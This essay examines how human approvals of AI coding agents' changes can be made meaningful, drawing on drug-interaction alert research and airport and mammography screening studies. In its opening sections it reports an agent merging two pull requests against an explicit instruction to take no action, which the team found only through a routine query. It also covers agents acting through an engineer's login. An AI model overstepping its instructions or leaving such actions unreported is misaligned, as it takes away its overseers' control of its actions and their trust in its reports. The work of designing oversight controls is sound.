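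When an agent opens a change, the number of human reviews it needs depends on who counts as the author. Manji's sessions opened 185 of the changes that an engineer's account approved after 3 October. If Manji is the author, one engineer's review is enough for each change. If the agent is the only author, each change needs two human reviewers, and the team would have to find another 185 human reviews in two weeks. The first reading is more practical, but it makes sense only if Manji knew what was in the changes, which the records do not establish.

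### Separate accounts and approvals that only people can give

Most of the remedies Manji proposes were still plans when he finished the paper.

| Remedy | Status at Bashi, three days after the study period |
|---|---|
| An approval counts only for the exact version merged | In use on the main branch and for releases |
| The merge script reads the result of the specific required test | In use |
| Agents have their own accounts | Planned |
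| Only approvals from people count | Planned |
| Only people can change the gate's settings | Planned |
| The team states what an approval asserts | Proposed |

Giving agents separate accounts comes first because the other identity checks depend on it. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that when an agent uses a person's login, no later log can distinguish the agent's actions from the person's. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends giving every agent a lasting identity linked to a named owner who is responsible for it.

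An agent with its own account can still have too many permissions. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that checked customers' identities for a consumer credit product. These agents had machine accounts, but the company's access system was designed for employees with fixed job duties and offered no routine way to limit an account to one agent's task. The accounts had far broader permissions than the work required, and access reviews found permissions that nobody could justify.

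Giving agents separate accounts would not stop them from approving changes either. On GitHub, the permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it submit reviews. Manji's solution is for the team to list only people as owners of the code and require an owner's approval for every merge. Agents could still review and comment, but their approvals would not meet this requirement. This works only if agents cannot use the owners' logins, so Manji would have to stop letting them use his.

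Since September 2026, administrators have been able to count Copilot's approvals towards the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The option is off by default and can be restricted to chosen files. A company could use it to approve changes to low-risk files without a human reviewer. Because the approval comes from Copilot and not from a colleague's account, an auditor can see that AI approved the change and decide whether that is good enough.

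### Approvals tied to one version

The most used remedy at Bashi was tying each approval to a specific version of the code. From 28 September, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals because the code had changed after the reviewer approved it. These cancellations affected a quarter of the pull requests, all but one of which received a new approval before the merge. Without the rule, an agent could add code after the review and merge it under the old approval.

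The rule also requires some repeat approvals that serve little purpose. In 29 of the 106 cases, the only new changes came from updating the pull request with the latest main branch. The first engineer said that approving an unchanged diff again was "close to zero effort". Reviewers could get used to such requests and miss a real change among them. A merge queue should reduce these requests, because it tests each approved change against the latest code without anyone having to update the pull request first. Bashi had prepared one but had not switched it on.

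Agents had split a redesign into eight pull requests, each building on the one before, and on 14 October one engineer's account approved all eight within ten minutes. An agent then merged seven of them into one another in 58 seconds. In six cases the approval no longer matched the code and the required test had not started. The merges broke no rule, because the gate covered only the main branch and releases. When the combined change of 1,325 lines reached the main branch, GitHub required a fresh approval, which the engineer's account gave about half an hour later. The record cannot show whether the engineer looked at the whole change again or relied on having seen the parts.

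Test results need the same precision as approvals. On 1 October the team's merge script read a general status instead of the required test and recorded four changes as passing. Three had failed the required test, and the fourth was merged before its test started. The script now reads the result of the required test for the exact version of each change.

### Controls outside the agents' reach

Written instructions did not reliably restrain the agents. In August, an agent assigned to research merged two pull requests despite an explicit instruction to take no action. The team learned of this from a routine query, not from the agent's report. Between 21 September and 8 October, the team added 45 standing corrections for later sessions to read. Only three were fully enforced by a technical mechanism, and 35 were only text.

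Manji therefore wants agents to be unable to change the gate's settings, while keeping permission to write and merge code. Manji acknowledges that separation of duties would require much the same without any agents, since one account at Bashi could approve changes, merge them and alter the rules for both. Agents made this weakness quick and routine to use, whereas a busy lead working alone would have had to do each step by hand. In a team of three, somebody has to administer the gate, and that person will probably also write code. The company could at least log every change to the settings, including who made it and why, and have another engineer read the log.

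The easiest proposal to carry out is to write down what an approval means. For the first engineer, it would mean that a person had checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, not that anyone had read every line. Clients and auditors could then judge whether that is enough for software that handles confidential documents, and the team could test whether reviewers do the checking described.

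Each decision also needs a record that an agent could not have written. A session note saying "the lead approved this" is only the agent's own assertion. Manji would accept an approval from an account that no agent can use. Rahman and colleagues similarly want evaluations of review tools to separate evidence produced by an agent from evidence validated by a responsible person or another independent source. An approval from a protected account would establish that a person accepted the change. To find out how much of it they had examined, the team would still have to ask them or plant a fault and see whether they noticed.

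## Drug-interaction warnings in hospitals: two decades of ignored alerts and attempted remedies

The records at Bashi could not show whether most approvals were justified. Hospitals can better judge responses to drug warnings, because a patient's record shows what the doctor ordered, which tests followed and often whether the patient came to harm. Researchers have used these records for more than two decades to study why doctors override warnings and how often they are right to do so.

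Many doctors order drugs through software that compares each order with the patient's record. The software raises an alert if, for example, the dose looks too high, the patient has a recorded allergy, or the drug interacts with one the patient already takes. An interaction may strengthen or weaken one of the drugs, or worsen a side effect they share.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes a system with about 5,000 interaction rules, used in 36 primary-care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. If an interaction could be life-threatening, the doctor has to stop one of the two drugs before continuing. If it is likely to cause serious injury, the doctor can either cancel the order or override the alert and continue by choosing a reason from a list, such as "Will monitor as recommended". Warnings about less serious interactions appear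 on the screen without interrupting the doctor.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports a rate near the top of that range at a 326-bed hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia. In 2020, the hospital's doctors placed 92,272 drug orders, which set off 7,098 interaction alerts, and they overrode 6,551 of those alerts (92%). They usually said that they would monitor the patient (33%), that they would adjust the dose (27%), or that the patient had already tolerated the combination (26%). They gave no reason for 13% of overrides.

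The Medina figures amount to about 19 interaction alerts a day for the whole hospital. Doctors can evidently override nearly all the alerts of one kind without receiving large numbers of them, although these doctors may have been getting many alerts of other kinds. Override rates have not clearly fallen over time either. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of two academic medical centres where the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013.

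### When overriding is the right decision

Two drugs that interact can still be the best treatment if the doctor adjusts the dose or watches for side effects. The doctor also usually has more information about the patient than the software does. The share of warnings that doctors override therefore doesn't measure how many mistakes they make.

Slight and colleagues reviewed 496 overrides individually and judged 68.2% appropriate. The overrides came from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, eight from each, so the appropriate share among typical prescribers may well be higher. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure (45 cases) or serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells (34 cases). The reviewers based these judgements on the known risks of each drug combination rather than on what happened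 to the patient.

Doctors did not always do what they had promised. In 121 of the appropriate overrides, the doctor had said they would monitor the patient, but the recommended test appears in the records for only 43 of these (35.5%), although the override screen offered a chance to order it. Across all stated reasons, doctors followed through on 214 of the 338 appropriate overrides. Only 43% of the whole sample were both appropriate and properly carried out.

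Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%, and for interaction alerts alone from 0% to 95%. Hospitals have different alerts and researchers used different criteria, so an average would mean little. But the overrides judged inappropriate do seem to be more dangerous. In one intensive-care study in the review, there were 16.5 potential or actual adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones.

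### Ten useless alerts for each useful one

If a share *p* of alerts calls for action, the number of useless alerts a clinician must read for each useful one is:

useless alerts per useful alert = (1 − p) / p

*Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified a change before the patient's next regular visit. For the rest, the doctor had already dealt with the problem or the interaction was irrelevant to that patient.

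The number of alerts pharmacists read for each one they act on depends on the rules that trigger the alerts. *Development and implementation of “Check of Medication Appropriateness” (CMA)* reports that hospital pharmacists checked 39,481 alerts over 18 months. They sent the doctor an electronic note for about 7% of them, and both sent a note and telephoned for 1.6%. Between 11 and 14 alerts led to no message for each one that did, depending on whether the 7% includes the 1.6%. *Development and assessment of PharmaCheck* describes a system with only twenty rules, aimed at major dangers. It produced 447 alerts in 132 days, and pharmacists made 90 interventions, or about one for every four alerts that led to none.

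The Medina hospital's 92% override rate doesn't show whether its doctors overrode the right alerts. If the one-in-eleven share applied there, about 645 of its 7,098 alerts would have been useful, and doctors with perfect judgement would have overridden the other 6,453. The real doctors overrode 6,551, which is 98 more, and accepted 547. If all the accepted alerts were useful, the doctors caught 85% of the dangerous orders. If they accepted alerts at random, they caught about 50 dangerous orders and let almost 600 through.

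### Thirty-eight and a half tablets

In July 2013, 16-year-old Pablo Garcia was in the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), for a routine colonoscopy. He had a rare genetic disease that caused frequent infections, according to HealthLeaders' *How medical tech gave a patient a massive overdose* (2015), and that evening he was due one tablet of the antibiotic Septra. According to EyeWorld, a magazine for eye surgeons, the hospital's software by default took doses for children under 40 kilograms in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The doctor thought she was entering the dose in milligrams, but the software multiplied it by the boy's weight, and the order came to 38½ tablets instead of one.

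In *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine at UCSF, describes an overdose that the software detected. The doctor clicked past an alert about it, and the pharmacist clicked past another. Colleagues had advised the doctor to "just ignore the alerts", according to *Alert Fatigue*, a US primer on patient safety. *The Doctor*, a chapter of Wachter's book about the case, mentions that even ordering Tylenol every four hours for a feverish child set off an alert. UCSF's doctors received 30,000 alerts a month and its pharmacists 160,000.

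The nurse, Brooke Levitt, was the last person who could have stopped the overdose. According to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016), she thought the dose seemed high and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. Instead she scanned the barcode on the first tablet, and the system confirmed that the dose was 39 tablets. But the scan only compared the tablets with the order, so it could not reveal that the order was wrong. The boy took them all. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived, according to WGBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016).

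The hospital's investigation, summarised in KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015), found several causes besides alert fatigue. The ordering software was too complex, the pharmacy was busy and distracting, and the nurse was working on an unfamiliar floor. The hospital's culture may also have discouraged staff from questioning authority or the computer. One case can't show that fewer alerts would have prevented the overdose, but this one does show that three successive checks can protect a patient much less than their number suggests. If each check had independently caught half of all such errors, one in eight would have passed all three. But the later checks could depend on the earlier ones, since the pharmacist could assume that the doctor had meant the dose, and the nurse could assume that both had checked it.

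Wachter argues that hospitals should go through their alerts one by one and remove those that everybody dismisses, because each unnecessary alert makes people less likely to read the necessary ones.

### Workload, repetition or habituation

That argument depends on why people stop responding. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations. Clinicians might be overloaded, with too much information and too little time to pick out the useful alerts, or they might become desensitised to an alert they have seen many times (habituation).

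The study used three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York. These clinicians received 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies, and 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. The researchers compared how often each clinician accepted alerts with how many patients they saw, how ill those patients were, how many alerts came up per visit, and how many were repeats, meaning alerts the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts were repeats.

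| Difference between clinicians | Likelihood of accepting a reminder |
|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower |
| Share of repeats five percentage points higher | 10% lower |
| More visits per year | No clear difference |

Each additional reminder per visit cut acceptance by 30%, so two more would roughly halve it (0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49). Clinicians who received more than the median of 3.2 reminders per visit accepted 15.8% of them, compared with 26.7% among the rest. The number of patients and visits made no measurable difference, so Ancker and colleagues concluded that alert fatigue comes from uninformative alerts and complex work rather than from the amount of work.

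Low acceptance could also be a cause of frequent reminders rather than a result. A reminder about a vaccination presumably comes back until somebody gives the vaccine, so clinicians who accept few reminders would receive more of them per visit, and more repeats. The data are consistent with this, since clinicians who had overridden a reminder the first time also overrode 87.9% of its repeats. A trial that switched off repeats for randomly chosen clinicians would settle the question.

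The test for habituation was also weak. If clinicians become desensitised, they should accept a new alert most often in its first months and less often later. Only six new reminders had enough data, and acceptance fell after an early peak for just one, a flu-vaccination reminder. Patients seen late in the season had probably already been vaccinated elsewhere. But these clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have been habituated to reminders in general before the new ones appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the response rate to clinical-trial recruitment alerts fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

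The drug alerts provided little evidence for or against either explanation, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and the rate could hardly fall further. Other research on workload is mixed. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes a study in which clinicians who wrote more prescriptions accepted fewer interaction alerts, though they would also have seen more alerts. An influential review cited by Ancker and colleagues found no relation across studies between the number of alerts and the share that doctors overrode.

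Asking clinicians how tired they are of alerts doesn't resolve this either. Some of the hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) felt little fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on them. Others quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart to do something else. The New York reminders usually appeared at that moment too, so bad timing may partly explain why clinicians accepted so few of them.

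### Removing low-value alerts

At a US children's hospital, doctors missed a relevant warning among many trivial ones, and a patient received a drug that caused a potentially lethal reaction. The hospital caught the mistake in time, and a team of doctors and pharmacists then switched off the alerts they considered irrelevant, according to KFF Health News' *Screen Flashes And Pop-Up Reminders*.

In a study at the same hospital, cited by Ancker and colleagues, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed irrelevant alerts. The removal alone could explain the fall, even if pharmacists paid no more attention to the remaining alerts. Suppose pharmacists accept 70 of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital removes 500 that they always override. They still accept the same 70, now out of 500, so the override rate falls from 93% to 86%. The pharmacists save time, but patients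 are no safer unless the pharmacists also begin to accept useful alerts that they used to dismiss.

If hospitals chose which alerts to remove only by override rates, as Wachter's rule suggests, they could delete useful alerts that doctors wrongly ignore. Naeem, Alwadie and colleagues (2022), in *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts*, instead reviewed the content of 11,350 alerts of the highest severity at a hospital in Jeddah. They found, for example, that the software treated the salt water used to dilute an antibiotic as a possible cause of allergy. They proposed refining 14 alerts and switching off four, which would have removed about 32% of the total, but did not test the effect on patients. AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, advises hospitals to start with only a few types of alert, because it is hard to decide later which ones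 to remove.

The best evidence comes from a trial in nine Dutch intensive-care units, published in *The Lancet* as *The effect of computerised decision support alerts* (2024). The units switched at different, randomly assigned times to a system that raised alerts only for drug combinations considered high-risk in intensive care, so researchers could compare units before and after the switch, and with units that had not yet switched. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that the number of high-risk combinations given to the trial's 9,887 patients fell by 12–14%. Patients also spent less time in intensive care, and staff properly monitored more of the remaining high-risk combinations.

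This trial measured which drugs patients received, so its results avoid the arithmetic that can make an override rate look better than it is. But only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before. The other four gained alerts, so the overall benefit did not come only from removing useless ones.

### Severity tiers

Another remedy is to make dangerous warnings look and work differently from minor ones. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals that used the same service to detect interactions. One displayed alerts according to severity and blocked orders that triggered the most severe ones, while the other did not distinguish alerts by severity.

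| | Tiered hospital | Untiered hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 31,876 | 39,474 |
| Accepted, all alerts | 29% | 10% |
| Accepted, most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Accepted, moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

The 100% acceptance rate does not measure attention, because doctors at the tiered hospital could not override those alerts. The moderately severe alerts are more informative because doctors could override them at either hospital. Doctors accepted these almost three times as often where the display showed their severity. But the comparison covered only two hospitals without random assignment, so other differences in staff or software could explain some of the gap. At the untiered hospital, doctors overrode two-thirds of the most severe alerts, so deleting the alerts doctors usually dismiss would have removed some of the most important warnings.

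### Reasons and passwords

Many systems make doctors give a reason before they override an alert, but the recorded reason is often uninformative. In the sample that Slight and colleagues examined, doctors chose "Other" 98 times and explained what they meant in only 18 of those cases. The missing follow-up tests show that doctors can enter even a sensible reason mainly because it is the quickest way to close the window.

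Overriding an alert takes much more effort at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan. When a drug's official instructions warn against a combination, the doctor must phone a pharmacist for a password that changes daily, then enter it with a reason. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, studied a year of these alerts. The system had logged 1,449, but many were repeats, triggered when a doctor re-entered the same order or a patient returned for the same drugs. After the researchers merged these, 170 alerts remained among 268,622 prescriptions.

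Doctors cancelled 59 of the 170 orders and obtained the password to override the alert for the other 111 (65.3%). These alerts were rare and serious, and nobody could override one by reflex, so the doctors had probably weighed the risk and accepted it. The most common override, for example, was to combine two kinds of drug for blood fats. The medical records showed no harm from the 111 overrides, but with so few cases the true rate of harm could be as high as about 3%. The recorded reason was nearly always "others", even after a telephone call.

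The hospital had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the 59 cancelled orders a simple pop-up would also have stopped. Nasuhara and colleagues suggest that after a doctor overrides an alert, the system should suppress it for a while for the same drugs and patient. This would spare doctors many calls, but a combination that was safe last month may be unsafe now if the patient's kidneys have deteriorated.

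### The near-compulsory stop

In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a still stronger barrier to prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic in the UCSF case. Taking both drugs greatly increases the risk of bleeding. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls the barrier a "nearly hard stop". It blocked the order unless the doctor certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

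The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the new barrier or to the existing procedure, in which a pharmacist intervened. In six months, the two groups set off 342 alerts. The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 57.2% of alerts in the barrier group and 13.5% in the other.

The university's ethics board then ended the trial early because four patients in the barrier group had to wait for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, though none of the four came to harm. The board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the barrier was so obviously effective that denying it to half the clinicians would be unethical.

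With the barrier, clinicians abandoned 111 of 194 orders. At the other group's rate, they would have abandoned about 26, so the barrier stopped roughly 85 additional orders, with one known delay for every 21 of these. The trial did not measure how many of the 85 patients would otherwise have bled, so we cannot tell whether the benefit justified the delays. Clinicians may have abandoned orders because they made a better choice or because they found the barrier too troublesome.

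The hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call the doctor about the combination. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reasons. Pharmacist calls, like the Dutch hospital units' high-risk list and PharmaCheck's twenty rules, spare doctors many useless alerts, but somebody still has to examine the cases. The pharmacists who checked 39,481 alerts in 18 months had about 72 a day, and they could tire of them too.

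### How well alerts work overall

Despite the high override rates, alerts change some prescriptions. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, 58 of which found that alerts improved prescribing. But most of the studies had weak designs. For instance, only 12 of the 56 non-randomised studies allowed for seasonal changes. Alerts improved prescribing in 89% of the non-randomised studies but in only 62% of the 13 randomised trials. Seven of the roughly ten studies that measured patients' health found a benefit.

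There is less evidence about the remedies. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) found that sorting alerts into tiers, requiring a reason for each override, and filtering alerts with machine learning had each proved feasible in single-site studies. A machine-learning filter learns which alerts a doctor usually dismisses and stops showing them. If a third of overrides are inappropriate, as in the sample from the heaviest overriders, the filter would also learn from those mistakes and hide some alerts the doctor should have read.

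### How far the comparison with agents holds

When doctors repeatedly dismiss drug alerts without reading them, they still rely on their own judgement, because they have already chosen the drug, usually with the patient in mind. A programmer who approves an agent's commands unread relies on the agent's judgement instead, and may be accepting something that no person has considered. A high override rate in a hospital is therefore less alarming than an equally high approval rate for agents, unless the agent or its other safeguards are very reliable.

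A drug alert appears because a rule has found a specific problem. Most permission prompts appear only because the agent wants to perform a certain kind of action, such as running a command, so they are weaker evidence of danger. Blocks by auto mode and comments from an AI reviewer are more like drug alerts, since both identify something that may be wrong. The research on overrides is most relevant to how people treat these blocks and comments.

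The UCSF nurse, Levitt, is a better comparison than the doctor for the approval itself. She had to accept an order she had not written and that the system had confirmed, much as a reviewer accepts a change that has passed its tests. AI is making such situations more common in medicine. In Atherton's *Dear Abby PharmD, Should I second-guess AI's Every Move?* (2026), an advice column, a pharmacist describes clicking through an AI system's advice without reading the full reasoning because the system had been right so often. This is only an anecdote, but it concerns automation bias rather than a doctor defending their own order.

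Hospitals also have an advantage when they remove alerts, because the same pairs of drugs recur. A hospital can study how each pair affects patients and decide whether its alert is worth keeping. Agents' changes vary much more, and two identical commands can have different effects. A software team can still record which kinds of change caused trouble, but it will need broader categories and will misclassify more changes.

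False alarms differ most in what they cost. A doctor who obeys a false alarm may withhold a drug that the patient needs. An agent stopped by mistake can usually try another way or wait for an answer. Suppose a share *p* of the stopped actions is dangerous, the harm from a dangerous action is *H*, and the harm from a needless stop is *D*. If every stop prevents the danger, stopping does more good than harm when:

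p × H > (1 − p) × D

If withholding a needed drug does a tenth as much harm as giving a dangerous one, blocking every order that triggers an alert prevents as much harm as it causes when one alert in eleven is correct. That was the share of useful alerts among the older primary-care patients, so blocking all their flagged orders would do about as much harm as good. When an agent is about to change a live database, a few minutes' delay might do a thousandth as much harm as a dangerous change. Stopping the agent would then be worthwhile even if only one stopped action in 1,000 was dangerous.

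This calculation favours compulsory stops for agents only if whoever handles the stop recognises the danger. If that person catches just 5% of dangerous actions, as testers did late in Anthropic's sessions, the stop prevents a twentieth of the harm but causes the same delay. About one stopped action in 50 would then have to be dangerous to justify it. Delay can also do harm in software, for example when an agent is repairing a service that customers cannot use. If a team blocks that repair until somebody is free to read it, the customers are left waiting, much as the patients waited for their antibiotic.

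## Airport bags and mammograms: keeping attention on rare faults

A drug alert shows the doctor where to look, but airport security officers who check X-ray images of luggage and radiologists who read screening mammograms (X-rays of the breast) usually have to find the problem themselves. Nearly all the images they see are harmless, and people miss targets more often when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. People who review agents' changes are in a similar position, and may catch a smaller share of faults as agents improve and faults become rarer.

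### Earlier stopping and a stricter threshold

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated the effect in 2005 with volunteers who searched images somewhat like those at an airport checkpoint. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) had people look for a tool among toys, birds and other objects. The table shows the results for the ten participants who could not change their answers.

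| Images with a target | Targets missed | False alarms | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

The last two columns follow from the average rates by the formulas of signal detection theory:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

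The hit rate is the share of targets found, and z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Sensitivity measures how well someone can tell a target from a harmless object, and the criterion measures how much evidence they need before reporting a target. Participants could tell tools from other objects equally well at all three tool frequencies, but they became more reluctant to report a tool as tools became rarer.

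Some of that reluctance is reasonable. Suppose a dark shape is 50 times as likely to appear in a bag with a weapon as in one without. A bag with this shape has a 98% chance of containing a weapon if half of all bags do, but only a 34% chance if one bag in a hundred does. But a missed weapon does just as much damage when weapons are rare, so a screener who considers only the odds will let too many through.

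*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion (how much evidence people needed before reporting a target) rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity (how well they could tell targets from non-targets) did not reliably change. The shift tended to be larger in smaller studies, so the average is probably somewhat too high.

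Searchers also give up sooner as targets become rarer, looking at fewer objects in each image, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Some misses, however, are hasty "no" answers that people recognize as wrong just after giving them. Fleck and Mitroff let another ten participants reverse their previous answer by pressing a key. At 2% prevalence, these participants at first missed 27% of tools, but their corrections reduced this to 10%, no worse than the miss rate at 10% prevalence.

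Corrections can't recover a target that nobody looked at. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tracked the eyes of 32 students who searched for two rare letters. The students missed 32% of the targets, and they had never looked at more than half of the ones they missed. A short delay between approval and merging would let a code reviewer take back a hasty approval, but it would not help if they never opened the faulty file.

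Fewer faults still escape review when faults are rarer, but the number of escapes falls less steeply than the number of faults. At Fleck and Mitroff's miss rates, reviewers checking 1,000 items would miss 19 of 100 faults at 10% prevalence and about six of 20 at 2% prevalence.

### Professional searchers

Training does not remove the effect. Wolfe and colleagues later tested 125 newly trained US airport screeners on five sets of simulated bags. Half the bags in the fourth set contained a threat, compared with at most 5% in each of the other sets. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the screeners did better on the fourth set and kept some of the improvement in the fifth, when threats were rare again.

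Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found a similar difference among radiologists. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists later read the same images in a special session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. They knew the second session was a test, which may account for some of the improvement.

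Searchers can also find common targets but miss rare ones. In a phone game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players searched bags for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%. Reviewers of agents' code could similarly get good at spotting the duplicated functions and weakened tests they see every week, but miss a rare error in how the program handles permissions.

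The effect may be smaller in code review. Fleck and Mitroff's participants took less than three seconds per image, whereas airport screeners take three to five seconds and radiologists 30 to 90. Fleck and Mitroff also cite a large radiology study from 2003 in which prevalence had no significant effect on accuracy. Code review is slower still, and depends more on reasoning than on spotting a shape. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right, and code reviewers seldom find out so quickly. The laboratory miss rates therefore don't predict miss rates in code review well, but reviewers who almost never find a serious fault will probably still expect fewer and stop looking sooner.

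### Fictional threats in real bags

Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. Airports typically do this for 1–4% of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the inserted image; otherwise, staff search the bag. When a screener misses a fictional threat, a message appears, according to *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005).

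The system records each screener's hit rate, the share of fictional threats they detect. In the European Union, screeners who fall below a minimum must take extra training. Buser and colleagues examined almost 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They also had the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

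Screeners caught 79% of the covert items. A screener one standard deviation above average on projections had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, which means a pass rate of about 85% rather than 79%. However, screeners caught projections more often than real items, so a screener who finds 90% of the fictional threats will probably find fewer than 90% of real ones.

Easy test items are one reason. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at another airport found 88% of the projected threat images and judged about a third of them unrealistic. Some weapons appeared to pass through the heel of a shoe, and others lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide them. Screeners who learn to recognise such images may look for signs of projection instead of weapons.

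Differences between people are also harder to measure when the items are easy. Hofer and Schwaninger compared each screener's hit rate on odd days with their hit rate on even days. Among 333 screeners of cabin bags, who found nearly everything, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.33 after seven months. Among 74 screeners of checked luggage, who faced harder images, the correlation was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six.

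### Whether planted threats improve detection

Projection could improve detection by making threats seem less rare, but the airport studies do not test this. All of Buser and colleagues' screeners worked with projections, so there was no comparison group without them. Hit rates rose over the four years, but this may be because the screeners came to recognise the stored images.

Laboratory experiments provide better evidence. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having people answer more slowly or search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues instead scattered single planted targets throughout the task. In their eye-tracking experiment, the hit rate for real targets rose from 68% to 76%, with no clear increase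 in false alarms.

The benefit depended on which targets were planted. In another experiment, participants searched for the letters T and O. When all the planted targets were the same letter, they found more real targets of that letter but no more of the other. Eye tracking showed that they looked at no more objects per image but looked first at those resembling the letter they had seen most often in the planted images, which may explain the result.

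Planted targets made up a quarter of the images in these two experiments, compared with about 3% at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, so the improvement at a real checkpoint may be much smaller. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also found that planting cancers did no better in simulated screening than having two people read each image. Planting targets is therefore a well-supported way to measure attention and a promising but less certain way to improve it.

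### Planting faults in code review

Anthropic's swapped-command test used this method for permission prompts, and a software team could do the same in code review. The number of planted faults needed for a given margin of error is approximately:

planted faults = 1.96² × catch rate × (1 − catch rate) / margin²

The 1.96 gives a range that should contain the true rate 95% of the time. Suppose the invented team from the first section limits its agents to the 13 changes a day that it can read carefully, or 65 a week, and plants a fault in 10% of them. If the true catch rate is about 60%, measuring it would take this long:

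| Margin of error | Planted faults | Weeks for the whole team | Weeks for one engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±20 percentage points | 24 | 4 | 18 |
| ±10 percentage points | 93 | 14 | 72 |
| ±5 percentage points | 369 | 57 | 284 |

The team could learn its overall catch rate within a few months, but it would need more than a year to learn much about a particular engineer. Airports can assess individual screeners because each one sees many projections. In Buser and colleagues' study, screeners saw an average of 345 every six months, or 2.9% of almost 12,000 bags. About a hundred projections are enough for a first indication of a screener's performance, but the researchers recommend using more to make decisions about individuals.

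Adding a fault to a copy of a real change takes less time than writing a separate fake change, because somebody has to read the real change anyway. If each fake change takes 20 minutes to write and 45 minutes to review, 93 faults take about 100 hours. If each fault added to a copy takes 20 minutes to prepare, and checking the clean version afterwards takes 10 minutes, 93 faults take about 47 hours. That is a little over three hours a week, or roughly 6% of the team's review time.

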